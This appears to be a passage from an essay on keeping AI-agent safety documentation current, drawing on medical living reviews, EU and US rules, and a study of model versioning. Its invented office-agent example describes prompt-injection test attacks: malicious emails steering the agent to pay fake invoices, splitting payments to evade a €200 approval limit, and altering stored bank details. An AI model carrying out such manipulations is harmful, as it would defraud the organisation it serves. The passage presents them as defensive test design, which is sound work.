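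It may have been sensible to close some of these reviews anyway. If no more trials are coming, searching for them is pointless, however weak the evidence is. But a reader who sees the label "stable" will probably assume the answer is settled. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* adds that Cochrane reviews do not routinely state whether the evidence is conclusive or whether more updates will follow, so it is hard to count how many teams stopped for a good reason.

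### Which triggers fit agents

Conclusive evidence is a poor reason to stop updating the safety record of an agent that is still changing, because the next change can invalidate the conclusion. It is a better reason when the operator has fixed the agent's model, prompts, tools and permissions, though attackers may still find new ways to trick the agent.

Ending upkeep because no new studies are expected is riskier still, since an agent may keep changing after outside researchers have lost interest in it. For agents, this makes sense only if the operator also expects no changes to the agent or the setting it works in.

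Lost relevance is the reason for ending upkeep that transfers best from medical reviews to AI agents, because an agent's withdrawal from service is a clear event. Engineers also stop updating a safety case when the system is withdrawn. But the withdrawal has to be complete, and customers may still run their own copies or other companies may have built products on the agent. If the company in the earlier example replaces its office agent but a subsidiary keeps using a copy with the old permissions, the record still matters to the subsidiary's staff. The record's keeper should find out who still uses the agent or anything derived from it, and either continue the record for them or hand it over to them. If the model's weights are freely downloadable, the developer may never be able to confirm that everyone has stopped using it.

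A lack of resources will end the upkeep of some agent records, as it does with living reviews in medicine, but the consequences will be worse because an abandoned agent record goes out of date much sooner. However, a company that can no longer afford to keep its agent's record current can reduce the agent's permissions, freeze its configuration or shut it down, whereas reviewers who run out of money cannot take a drug off the market.

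Somebody also has to decide what happens to a retired document, and the handbooks that Larkin and colleagues compared differ widely on this. Germany's association of medical societies removes expired guidelines from its website and gives archived copies only to the societies that led their development. Scotland's guideline network removes the text but keeps the title on its list, marked as withdrawn, with the reason. Australia's medical research council keeps retired guidelines in an online archive with a notice that it no longer endorses them. The Australian approach seems best for agents, because people may need the old record to investigate harm discovered after an agent is no longer in use.

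The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, offers an example to avoid. When it drops a topic, its website normally keeps listing the topic as "active" until at least five years after the original recommendation.

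## What should trigger an update?

A living document needs a rule for when to revise it. The rule can set a regular date, such as the first of every month, or name an event, such as the arrival of a new tool. Living reviews often use both. The team searches for new evidence on set dates, then decides from what it finds whether to write a new version.

### Intervals and events in medicine

Cochrane tells teams in living mode to search the main research databases and trial registers every month, and sources such as conference proceedings less often. When it wrote this guidance, it did not think teams could also publish a new version every month, so each team chooses one of two rules for when to publish and writes it into the protocol. Ideally, the team updates the review whenever new evidence is likely to affect the conclusions. If it expects a large volume of evidence, it can update at a fixed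 interval instead. The busiest of Cochrane's pilot reviews came out every four months.

It makes sense to update a review at fixed intervals when trials arrive constantly, because nearly every search finds something that might matter, and a team that reacted to each finding would never finish a version. Where trials are rare, it makes more sense to update when new evidence appears, since most scheduled versions would contain nothing new.

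Under the event rule, the team sorts the results of each monthly search by how much they are likely to change the conclusions, much as Elliott and colleagues proposed. It can leave minor studies for later if its protocol allows this and the editors agree. If the evidence probably changes the findings, the team starts a full update and keeps searching every month, because another important trial may appear before the new version is published.

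Telling minor studies from important ones is difficult. A team can try to predict how a new study would change the result, or it can add the data and rerun the analysis. Rerunning is more reliable, but it requires much of the work that an update rule is meant to save. Shojania and colleagues used numerical thresholds to count outdated reviews, but Cochrane considers no threshold to be established for deciding when to publish an update. It suggests also checking whether the certainty rating or the direction of the effect has changed, and whether the new studies report serious harms or cover new treatments or groups of patients.

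Siafis, McCutcheon and colleagues (2023), in *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, set out a rule that combines a date with an event. Their protocol belongs to GALENOS, a programme of living reviews on mental health, and covers a new type of drug for psychosis that researchers have tested on animals and people. Every three months the team checks for new information and starts an update only if that information is likely to make a substantial difference, for example to the direction, size or precision of an effect. Otherwise it gives priority to other GALENOS reviews. The rule's main attraction for an organisation with many reviews is that topics with little important new information take up little staff time.

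When the team wrote the protocol, two late-stage trials of ulotaront, one of these drugs, had just found no advantage over placebo, although an earlier trial had found one. Under the rule, results like these clearly call for an update, while a small study that agrees with all the earlier evidence does not. The protocol gives no numerical threshold for the cases in between, so the team has to use its judgement.

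The protocol is also inconsistent about updates. In the abstract, the team promises "trimonthly updates of the review", but in the methods section it commits only to a check every three months. Someone who read only the abstract might think a nine-month-old version had been neglected, even if the team had checked it three times and found nothing important. The keeper of an agent record can avoid this confusion by stating separately how often somebody checks the agent and what would lead to a new version.

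### Why a panel of experts rejected mechanical rules

Cochrane adopted its present approach after simpler ones failed. It first wanted teams to update reviews whenever new evidence appeared, then every two years, and later according to need and priority. *When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) describes this history and reports the conclusions of a 2014 panel of review authors, editors, statisticians and guideline developers. The panel wrote that "mechanical rules appear unworkable" and proposed a checklist instead.

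Using the checklist, the team first considers whether the old review's question still matters and whether the review was done well. Dentists use amalgam fillings less and less, for example, so a review of them probably needs no update. If the old review used poor methods, the team may do better to start again with a new protocol. The team then looks for new studies, new information about old studies, and new methods. Finally, it judges whether any of this would change the review's findings or credibility enough to justify the effort.

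The panel's examples show what a purely numerical rule would miss:

- **A better method.** A review of iron supplements and malaria had found no significant difference between iron and placebo. An update that added a formal rating of certainty could conclude, with high certainty, that iron does not cause extra cases of malaria.
- **A new setting.** The benefits of steroids for women in preterm labour seemed settled. A large trial in 2015 then found that programmes to promote the treatment in low- and middle-income countries increased deaths among newborns.
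- **Credibility.** A trial of deworming with two million children did not change the conclusion of the existing review. The authors updated it anyway, because readers would not have trusted a review that left out such a large trial.
- **News about an old study.** A follow-up paper on a cancer drug left the estimated effects essentially unchanged but revealed a source of bias in the original trial, which lowered the reviewers' opinion of several results.

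All four have plausible counterparts for agents. Researchers may publish a stronger attack method, or a company may offer an agent to teenagers after testing it only with office staff. A well-known incident with a similar product may lead readers to expect a comment, even if the company's own agent is not vulnerable. Or somebody may discover that the test questions leaked into the model's training data, so an old score means less than it seemed to.

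Researchers have built tools to make the decision to update less subjective. In the Ottawa method, reviewers use a review's three largest and three most recent trials to find new ones in a simple database search, then look for signals such as a change in statistical significance. In the RAND method, they search five major journals and the American drug regulator's website, and ask experts whether the findings still hold. Garner and colleagues found little outside validation of such tools. In *Updating a review*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) still report no consensus on when to update and leave the decision to each review's authors.

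Relying on judgement alone is a bigger problem for agents than for medical reviews. The people who decide whether a record needs an update are often those who would have to do the work, and at a company they may also want to release the product on time. A workable compromise is a fixed list of events that always trigger a check, with judgement used afterwards to decide how much to redo.

Researchers who plan a meta-analysis while the trials are still running can take a stricter approach. In *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) advise them to fix the triggers for analysis before anybody knows the results. In one version, the team waits until the finished trials have enough participants to detect an effect and make up a large share of the evidence it expects. Fixing the triggers in advance prevents anyone from timing the analysis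 to get a favourable result. Before it sees any scores, a developer could likewise decide which tests it must finish to publish a new version of a record.

### Measure 7.6 of the EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) contains the most detailed update rule for AI. Companies can sign the code to help demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, whose working-group chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models capable enough to cause society-wide harm.

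Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory has to write a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these providers. In it, the signatory justifies why the systemic risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. It gives five examples of such grounds:

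1. One of the conditions that the provider listed in advance has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will. Propensities are its behavioural tendencies, and affordances are roughly what its tools and access allow it to do. Further training, additional tools, or more computing power while the model is answering could all cause such a change.
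3. People's use of the model, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially, or will.
4. A serious incident or a near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
5. The assessment itself has come into doubt, because its tests no longer reflect real use, because much better test methods now exist, or for some other reason that suggests it is materially inaccurate.

The list is not exhaustive, and a new tool or incident requires an update only if the provider concludes that it materially undermines the justification. This gives the provider considerable discretion, much as the GALENOS team has in deciding what counts as "substantial".

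The advance list of conditions could reduce this discretion if providers make the conditions testable. For example, a provider might state that its justification fails if outsiders get past a named safeguard in more than 1 per cent of attempts, which anyone with the test results can check. A condition such as "a significant change in the threat landscape" would be nearly useless, because the provider could always argue that the change was not yet significant.

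Several of the grounds also cover changes that have yet to happen. Reviewers in medicine have to wait for trials to report, but a developer knows what it is about to release. So when a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, the measure requires the provider to complete the full risk assessment and the updated report before making the change available. For other triggers, the provider should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, but the measure doesn't specify a number of days.

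The provider must give the AI Office access to the new report within five business days of its confirmation. The Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the provider is acting in good faith and immediately sends an interim report with the justification and any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

A fixed interval supplements the event triggers. If the model is among the provider's most capable on the market, the AI Office must get an updated report at least every six months. The provider can skip this in any of three situations:

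- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than an already assessed reference model for every systemic risk that the provider has identified.

The exception for unchanged models is the weakest part of the measure. A record can become misleading while the model stays the same, for example when attackers find a new technique. Doubts about the old assessment would still be grounds for an update, but only if the provider noticed them, and a compulsory six-monthly update would be most useful when the provider is not paying attention. The six-month interval also stops applying once newer models have overtaken the old one, although customers may keep running agents on it for a long time.

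Each updated report must include the results of the full assessment, although the provider need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. It must also include a changelog explaining how and why the report has changed, with a version number and a date.

Between these updates, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they set themselves, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or user access, among other things. They also monitor the model after release through user feedback, incident reports and outside evaluators. Living reviews work in a similar way, with frequent light checks and a full update only when a check gives a reason for one.

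### American laws and developers' own schedules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, ties documentation to releases. It defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires their developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, since the law does not specify this. They must review the framework at least once a year, and if they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

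The yearly review under SB 53 covers the company's general procedures, not its report on a particular model. The law does not require a developer to revise the transparency report for a model it has not modified, even after someone finds a serious weakness. Under the Code of Practice, the same discovery could be grounds for an update.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows the Californian law on the yearly framework review and the report for substantially modified models, but it gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California. An incident report is also a natural trigger for checking the agent record, but neither law links the two.

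Developers have also set their own schedules, at first based mostly on training inputs. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 set a goal of running new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. The policy's third version, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months.

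Training compute is a poor trigger for updating an agent record, because connecting a model to a bank account uses none. Its advantage is that a developer can measure it before running any tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 comes closer to what an agent record needs, because it covers agentic systems that substantially advance the capability frontier and significant deployment changes that make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. All of these schedules are voluntary and developers can rewrite them, though they may have a legal duty to follow a framework they have published.

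### Changes that the rules for models miss

The Code of Practice states that its safety chapter is relevant only for providers of models "and not AI systems", but this does not entirely exclude the scaffold. Providers should consider the software they can reasonably foresee others building the model into, and the examples in Measure 7.6 mention additional tools and integrations. If a provider runs its own agents on the model, it must also monitor the model in those agents.

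Three gaps remain. The duty to finish the report before release applies to "a deliberate change to a model", and it is unclear whether that includes giving an agent a new browser tool without changing the model's weights. A company that builds an agent on another company's model has no duties under this chapter unless it is itself a provider of such a model, and the model's provider may never hear about the new tool. Finally, the measure covers only systemic risks, but an agent can seriously damage a small firm by paying a fraudulent invoice without posing a systemic risk.

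SB 53 has a similar limit. Its trigger is a substantial modification to a frontier model, so adding a new scaffold to an unmodified model probably does not qualify. Yet Gringras found that one scaffold lowered the average safety score by seven points even though the models had not changed.

The company that operates an agent therefore needs triggers of its own. It could reasonably start a check whenever one of these things happens:

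- Somebody changes the model, the system prompt, a tool, a permission or the way the agent stores memories.
- The agent gets a new group of users or access to new data.
- An incident or near miss occurs with this agent or a similar one.
- Researchers publish an attack that might work on it, or show that one of the tests in its record is unreliable.

The operator makes the changes in the first two groups itself, so it can complete the check before they take effect. It cannot do this when the model's provider updates the model silently, so it also needs regular tests, which it can partly automate. If there is one material change every two months, as assumed earlier, catching four-fifths of the changes before release would raise the share of time a record is current from 32 to about 75 per cent, even if the keeper looked for the rest only every six months.

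### The office agent gets a payment tool

The office agent could previously spend money only through the booking site, and a person approved every payment. The company now connects a tool that pays invoices from its bank account. Payments up to €200 go through automatically, and a manager must approve larger ones. The model, system prompt and other tools stay the same.

For each field, the keeper of the record can check whether the new tool affects anything the evidence depends on. This is better than retesting everything, which would be expensive and mostly unnecessary.

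| Field | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Rewrite | The old list is now wrong |
| Human approval of payments | Rewrite and test | The old statement is false for small payments, and the €200 limit is a new safeguard |
| Resistance to malicious emails | Test again with payment requests | The old emails never tried to make the agent pay an invoice |
| Malicious-email filter | Keep the old result and add fake invoices | The filter works before the agent reads the mail, but nobody has tried it on this type of fraud |
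| Memory | Test | An attacker could try to replace a supplier's stored bank details |
| Accuracy of travel bookings | Repeat a small sample | The task is the same, but an extra tool may affect how the agent chooses between tools |
| Model version and the provider's own test results | Keep | They describe the model, which has not changed |
| Past incidents | Keep, and revise the response plan | The history is still true, but staff now need to know how to stop a payment |
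| Overall safety judgement | Reconsider | The possible harm has grown |

The test of the approval limit should include attempts to get around it. For example, the agent might be emailed a request to pay a €1,000 invoice in five instalments of €200, each small enough to go through without a manager. If the payment software adds up all payments to the same supplier, the limit will hold whatever the model does, but if the software checks each payment separately, the limit depends on the model detecting the trick.

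The result for malicious emails can stay the same while the conclusion drawn from it changes. Suppose the agent still ignores hidden instructions in 95 per cent of cases. Previously, a successful attack would put an unwanted booking in front of an employee, who would probably reject it. Now each one could cost the company €200. If 100 malicious emails got past the filter and the agent obeyed five of them, the company could lose €1,000. A failure rate that was tolerable last week may no longer be acceptable.

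Whoever maintains the documentation also needs enough new tests. If the agent resists every one of n independent attacks, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true failure rate is roughly 3/n. Thirty attacks without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, and it takes about 300 to bring that limit down to 1 per cent. The result applies only to attacks like those in the test.

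Keeping a field in the documentation without retesting it always carries some risk. Many scaffolds give the model a description of every available tool, so connecting the payment tool slightly changes the text the model reads before it does anything. Maintainers should therefore repeat a sample of the booking tests, even though booking has nothing to do with invoices.

### False alarms from repeated tests

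A keeper who repeats tests after every change will sometimes see a decline that is not there. Statisticians often call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If nothing has changed, a single test at this level gives a false alarm with probability 0.05. The probability that k independent tests all avoid one is 0.95^k, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

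1 − 0.95^k

If nothing has changed and each test is run at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23 per cent after five independent tests and 64 per cent after twenty. The chance is the same whether the maintainer tests one field after each of twenty releases or twenty unrelated fields after one release.

The formula does not hold if the tests share data. In a living meta-analysis, each update adds new trials to the old ones, so successive results overlap. Whoever maintains an agent is more likely to compare every new version with the same original score, so these tests also share data. The table gives the probability of at least one false alarm in each case, assuming equal sample sizes and approximately normal results.

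| Number of tests | Independent tests | New versions compared with one shared baseline | One growing set of data, analysed repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 25% |

When tests share data, the risk of a false alarm is lower but still well above 5 per cent. If the team keeps testing a growing set of data indefinitely, it will eventually get a false alarm. Comparing every version with the same baseline causes a different problem. If the original version happened to score unusually well, all later versions will tend to look worse, and false alarms will come in runs. Five alarms in a row look like strong evidence of a decline, but they may all result from one lucky score at the start. Testing the original version on a much larger sample makes this less likely.

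Sequential methods keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent by requiring stronger evidence at each test. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent among the planned tests. For example, five independent tests at the 1 per cent level have a combined risk of 4.9 per cent. Methods from clinical trials take into account the overlap between successive analyses, so they can use less strict thresholds for the same protection.

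A newer approach uses e-values, which do not require a fixed number of tests. An e-value is like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one euro and bets, at fair odds, against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 euros is at most one in twenty, however often the gambler stops to count. Seidler and colleagues describe a meta-analysis method that uses e-values so that researchers can update the results at any time. Researchers have fully implemented it only once, in six trials of vaccination for healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The method can need more participants to detect a real effect, and trial teams must share their data continuously.

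Medical researchers have not settled whether living reviews need such corrections. Elliott and colleagues discussed them as a remedy when first proposing the format, but Cumpston and Flemyng report that Cochrane explicitly discourages formal sequential methods for updated meta-analyses, except where researchers planned the series of studies in advance. One argument for Cochrane's position is that a review mainly estimates an effect and its uncertainty. People running a trial need a rule for deciding whether to stop it, but reviewers can publish the new estimate with its margin of error and leave the decision to others.

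By the same reasoning, much of the work on an agent record needs no statistical correction. The keeper does not need a significance test to know that the company has connected a payment tool. Nor is one needed to report that the current version ignored malicious instructions in 93 per cent of 400 emails, with the margin of error, as long as the keeper does not also claim that the agent has become worse.

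Correcting for multiple tests becomes relevant when a test result automatically starts a laborious update or blocks a release. Even then, the stricter threshold has the serious drawback of missing more real declines. Suppose the agent's resistance to malicious emails truly falls from 95 to 90 per cent, and the keeper tests each version on 400 emails. At the 5 per cent significance level, the test detects the decline about 77 per cent of the time. If the keeper divides the 5 per cent among twenty planned tests, the detection rate drops to about 37 per cent. For a safeguard on a bank account, missing a real decline is usually much worse than investigating a false alarm.

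It is often better to keep the first test sensitive and repeat it after an alarm. If both tests use the 5 per cent level and fresh samples from both versions, the probability of two false alarms in a row is 0.25 per cent for each release, or just under 5 per cent over twenty releases. The pair would still detect the decline in the example about 59 per cent of the time. To repeat the test, the keeper needs access to the old version, but the provider may have already withdrawn it. While the second test is running, the company can require approval for all payments.

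By the same arithmetic, repeated testing can also let a bad release pass. If a new version fails its safety test 95 per cent of the time, a team that reruns the test until it passes has a 64 per cent chance of success within twenty attempts. The update rule should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, and the record should include every run, including failures.

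## How should versions and changes be recorded?

A keeper who updates a record also has to show readers what changed. Someone who read the office agent's record in September and comes back in December will want to know whether the record is current, which entries are new, and whether the agent in use is the one staff tested. Living reviews have a detailed standard for reporting changes, and a few teams have found good ways to keep readers informed between versions. Medicine is less help with identifying the tested system, because doctors can usually tell what the patients in a trial took from the drug's name and dose.

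### The reporting standard for living reviews

PRISMA is a widely used checklist of what authors should report in a systematic review. The 2024 extension for living reviews by Akl and colleagues adds four items:

1. Living mode parameters: how often the team will search each source and carry out each later step, what could make it act sooner, and how it plans to retire the review.
2. Changes to the methods since the preceding version, with reasons, and whether the team also applied the new methods to studies it had already included.
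3. Changes to the results, such as newly included studies, studies that the team has removed, and shifts in the findings that affect their interpretation.
4. The authors of each version and their roles.

If the methods or results have not changed, the authors should state this too, so that returning readers can skip those parts.

Living mode parameters can set separate schedules for different tasks rather than a single update interval. In one example from Akl and colleagues, a team reviewing COVID-19 treatments planned to search, screen and extract data every day and post new combined results online every week. It would republish the formal Cochrane review at least every six months, or as soon as the certainty of the evidence changed. The keeper of an agent record could similarly check the configuration daily, repeat a few tests monthly and publish a full version twice a year.

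Another team reported that it had stopped searching Chinese databases in February 2021 because they had not yielded studies that meaningfully changed the evidence. Without that note, readers might have thought Chinese researchers had stopped running trials. But Akl and colleagues found no published example of a team stating whether it had applied its new methods to the older studies. Agent records badly need this statement, because if staff switch to harder malicious emails and the score falls, readers have to know whether anybody tried the new emails on the old version. Otherwise they can't tell whether the agent got worse or the score fell because of method drift, meaning changes in the tests that make versions hard to compare.

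Each version should list its own authors, because teams often change. A living review can need many people for its first version and only a few for later updates. Authors should also report funding and competing interests separately for each version. For an agent, an outside laboratory might have tested the first version and the developer's own staff the fifth, which would affect how much a reader trusts each result.

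In a living systematic review, authors only have to describe changes since the preceding version, because a cumulative list would be a burden to write and read. This suits a review with five versions, but an agent record might have thirty, and a reader returning after a year would have to work through a long series of small changes. Storing the record as separate fields lets software compare any two versions on request.

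The standard distinguishes full reports, which contain all the usual sections of a review, from partial reports, which refer readers to an earlier version for the rest. A partial report can be as short as a statement that the team found no new studies. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* (Kahale, Elkhoury and colleagues, 2022) examined 279 publications from 76 living reviews. Half were partial updates, 16 per cent were full updates, and the rest were protocols and first versions. Among the updates, 23 per cent gave no numbers for the search results, but the abstract of the paper's third version inconsistently puts that share at 32 per cent.

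Partial reports save authors work but can leave readers to piece together the current state from several documents. An agent record is short enough that its keeper can publish a complete new record with each change, along with a brief note of what changed.

The standard is based on expert agreement, and nobody has yet shown that it helps readers. Sixty-seven of the 76 people invited to the panel took part, but Akl and colleagues could not recruit any consumers, the people who use the care under review.

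### Keeping readers informed between versions

Authors can change a review's status notice without issuing a new version. Akl and colleagues recommend that the notice state whether the review is continuing or being retired, with the reason for any retirement. If the review is continuing, the notice should give the expected date of the next version, list eligible studies found since the last version, and explain whether the team is adding them. It should also give its own date and the date of the latest search. Authors whose journal will not publish such notices can put them on a web page.

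A notice for the office agent, a few days before it gets its payment tool, might read:

> As of 28 October 2026, this record is in living mode. Version 6 describes the agent in use today. On 2 November the company will connect a tool for paying invoices, which version 6 does not cover. Version 7 is due the same day. Tests of the payment limit are complete, and tests of the agent's memory are still running. Staff last checked the model, prompts, tools and permissions on 28 October.

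Notices about a review's status between updates are rare in medicine. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 20 reviews that were still in living mode in June 2023. Only one gave readers access to studies found after publication. Several review authors believed that their conclusions still held, but the Cochrane Library gave them no simple way to say so. One complained, "We do not need further updates, but there is no way to show that."

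The exception was a review of Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment that combines nirmatrelvir and ritonavir. Its team reported its surveillance between versions in a public spreadsheet on the Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research materials. Kahale and colleagues propose a layout for tracking searches, with a tab for each source and a summary tab. The summary tab has one row per update, with columns for the number of reports found, the number left after each stage of screening, and how many of those belong to new studies. A similar log for an agent would have one row per check, with the date, what staff compared, what had changed and what they decided. A row is useful even when nothing has changed, because it shows that the check was done.

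During the pandemic, authors updating living reviews in *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a short alert if new studies left the conclusions unchanged and a major update if the conclusions had changed. For the journal's living review on masks, the eighth alert, in 2022, was two pages long, and the final major update, in 2023, was nine. De Silva and colleagues recommend this model. It lets busy doctors tell from the title whether to read on. An AI developer could copy it, but would be tempted to publish awkward results as short alerts, so it should set the rule for choosing between the formats in advance.

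Cochrane's review of e-cigarettes as an aid to quitting smoking has the longest public record of the three. Its fifth living update, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025 but includes evidence only up to 1 March 2025, so it was eight months behind when published. The team covers such gaps by searching every month and telling readers what it has found, and it plans to keep updating the review until at least 2027.

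The version history in the January 2025 edition of *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* has dated entries from almost every month starting in December 2020. In October 2022 the review team listed one new completed study, with a link, and three new ongoing ones, and in November it reported finding nothing new. The team also recorded corrections there, such as moving some data on serious adverse events to the right comparison in September 2021. Since March 2023 the history has referred readers to a University of Oxford web page for the monthly results. The team behind a related review, *Interventions for quitting vaping*, publishes its monthly searches on the same page.

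The history also shows that fixed labels can't always convey what kind of change was made. The team labelled its September 2021 update "conclusions have changed", but explained underneath that the conclusions for the primary outcomes were largely unchanged. The update had added a new outcome and new comparisons, which the label did not distinguish from a reversal of the main finding.

Numbers can also be inconsistent within a single version. In the abstract, Lindson and colleagues report that people using nicotine e-cigarettes were 55 per cent more likely to quit than people using nicotine replacement such as patches or gum. The figure in the summary table is 51 per cent, from the same nine trials. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion, but it is a good reason to store each result in one place and have software copy it wherever it appears.

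In 2016 Cochrane proposed that authors mark each review "No update planned", "Up to date" or "Update pending" and give a reason, but according to De Silva and colleagues, it never implemented the system. Agent records need one more label, for a record that its keeper knows is wrong. If an agent has started paying invoices without approval and its record still describes a person approving every payment, "Update pending" is too mild.

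### Matching the tested system to the deployed one

All of this assumes the record describes the agent people are using. *Silent Updates* offers the most direct evidence on whether outsiders can check this for the underlying model. For the paper, two researchers scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also assessed seven hosting services that run models for customers, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI.

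The scorecard for the nine providers has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points, about matters such as version names, changelogs and safety reports. One researcher did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and kept a dated quotation as evidence for each score. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researcher searched for counterexamples. The co-author then audited the evidence.

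The companies' average score was 16.4 points, or 44 per cent of the maximum. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22 and Anthropic 20, while Meta came last with 8. These totals combine very different things, such as how much notice a company gives before it withdraws a model, so the individual answers are more informative.

| What the researchers looked for | Providers that had it |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
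| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Changelog entries on changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A list of the versions that general names currently refer to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that they are using the version tested | 0 of 9 |

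Most providers publish substantial safety results, but customers cannot be sure that the results apply to the model answering their requests. For example, API customers can request a version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025, but OpenAI's system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which dated version produced them. General names are even less precise. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months.

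Anthropic came closest to a full match. It said it ran the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released version, which customers can request by name. However, some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores do not describe the released version.

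A model's behaviour and availability can also depend on the hosting service. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. Quantization, the rounding of a model's weights to save memory, can affect behaviour too, but Together AI was the only host to disclose it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days.

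Replicate, another host, identifies versions better. It labels each one with a hash, a short code computed from the files, so any change to the files produces a different code. A tester can note the hash and request the same version later, but must still trust Replicate to run the files that match it. Independent testing could also help reveal changes, but the terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

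The study measures what companies disclose, not how often they change models silently. DeepSeek's ten releases were in its public release notes, so they are evidence that a name can stay the same when the model changes, but they are not silent updates. Meta scored low partly because its API was open only as a preview or through a waiting list for part of the study. There is also a small inconsistency in the number of providers that document changes in behaviour, which is four in the text but three in the score beside it. These problems don't weaken the main finding much, because a single clear counterexample would have refuted the zero in the last row, and the researchers found none.

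They propose to replace vague duties to report "material" changes with rules for three kinds of change. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour would require an update to the documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool would require a logged disclosure within a fixed period. The last rule would be the most helpful to people who keep records of agents, because they could learn of a change before anyone had measured its effects. The researchers offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

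### How developers amend their system cards

Developers have no common way of correcting or extending a system card. Anthropic lists corrections in a changelog inside the document, as in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Silent Updates* notes that xAI used the model card for a later model, Grok 4.1, to correct an error in its earlier reporting. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports how the model's refusals and safety results differ from Gemini 3 Pro's.

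Anthropic's approach is the best of these for someone who already relies on a card, because it puts the correction in the document that contained the mistake. A person who opens only xAI's earlier card may never learn of the error. Google's comparison helps customers decide whether to switch models, but it covers differences between two releases, not changes to one model after release. The EU Code of Practice requires a changelog for Model Reports, which should make Anthropic's approach more common, at least in the documents regulators see.

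Sidhpurwala and colleagues offer a more detailed template and illustrate it with an invented history of a health chatbot. Users find they can get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer strengthens a filter, rewrites part of the system prompt and publishes version 1.3 of the card. The entry for this version gives the date, the type of change, the parts of the system affected, a link to the incident report and a number for the hazard. Security researchers number software flaws in a similar way, so everybody can refer to the same flaw.

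The sample history has two weaknesses that a real one should avoid. It skips from version 1.0 to 1.2, so a reader cannot tell whether 1.1 is missing or never existed. In the entry for version 1.2, the developer reports adjusting the model's parameters to make it faster and states that no safety components were affected. But a model can behave differently even if its filters are unchanged, as Kaplan found when switching off a model's reasoning. The developer should list in the entry the safety tests it repeated, or state that it repeated none.

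### A specimen record for the office agent

The table shows the office agent's record before and after the company connects the payment tool. All the details are invented, and the last two columns give the dates as of version 7.

| Field | Version 6, 1 October | Version 7, 2 November | Last changed | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and host | Fixed version of 12 August, from the provider's own API | Same | 20 August | 2 November |
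| System prompt | Revision 14 | Same | 3 September | 2 November |
| Scaffold | Release 3.2, with three tool descriptions | Release 3.2, with four tool descriptions | 2 November | 2 November |
| Tools | Mailbox, calendar, booking site | The same, plus invoice payments from the company's account | 2 November | 2 November |
| Payment approval | A person approves every payment | Automatic up to €200; a manager approves larger payments | 2 November | 2 November |
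| Memory | Employees' travel preferences | The same, plus suppliers' bank details | 2 November | 2 November |
| Email filter | Revision 8; stopped 270 of 300 malicious emails | Same; also stopped 255 of 300 fake invoices | 30 October | 30 October |
| Resistance to malicious emails | Ignored 380 of 400 | Ignored 376 of 400 that asked for a payment | 29 October | 29 October |
| Attempts to get round the €200 limit | Not applicable | None of 300 succeeded | 27 October | 27 October |
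| Attempts to alter stored bank details | Not applicable | None of 100 succeeded | 30 October | 30 October |
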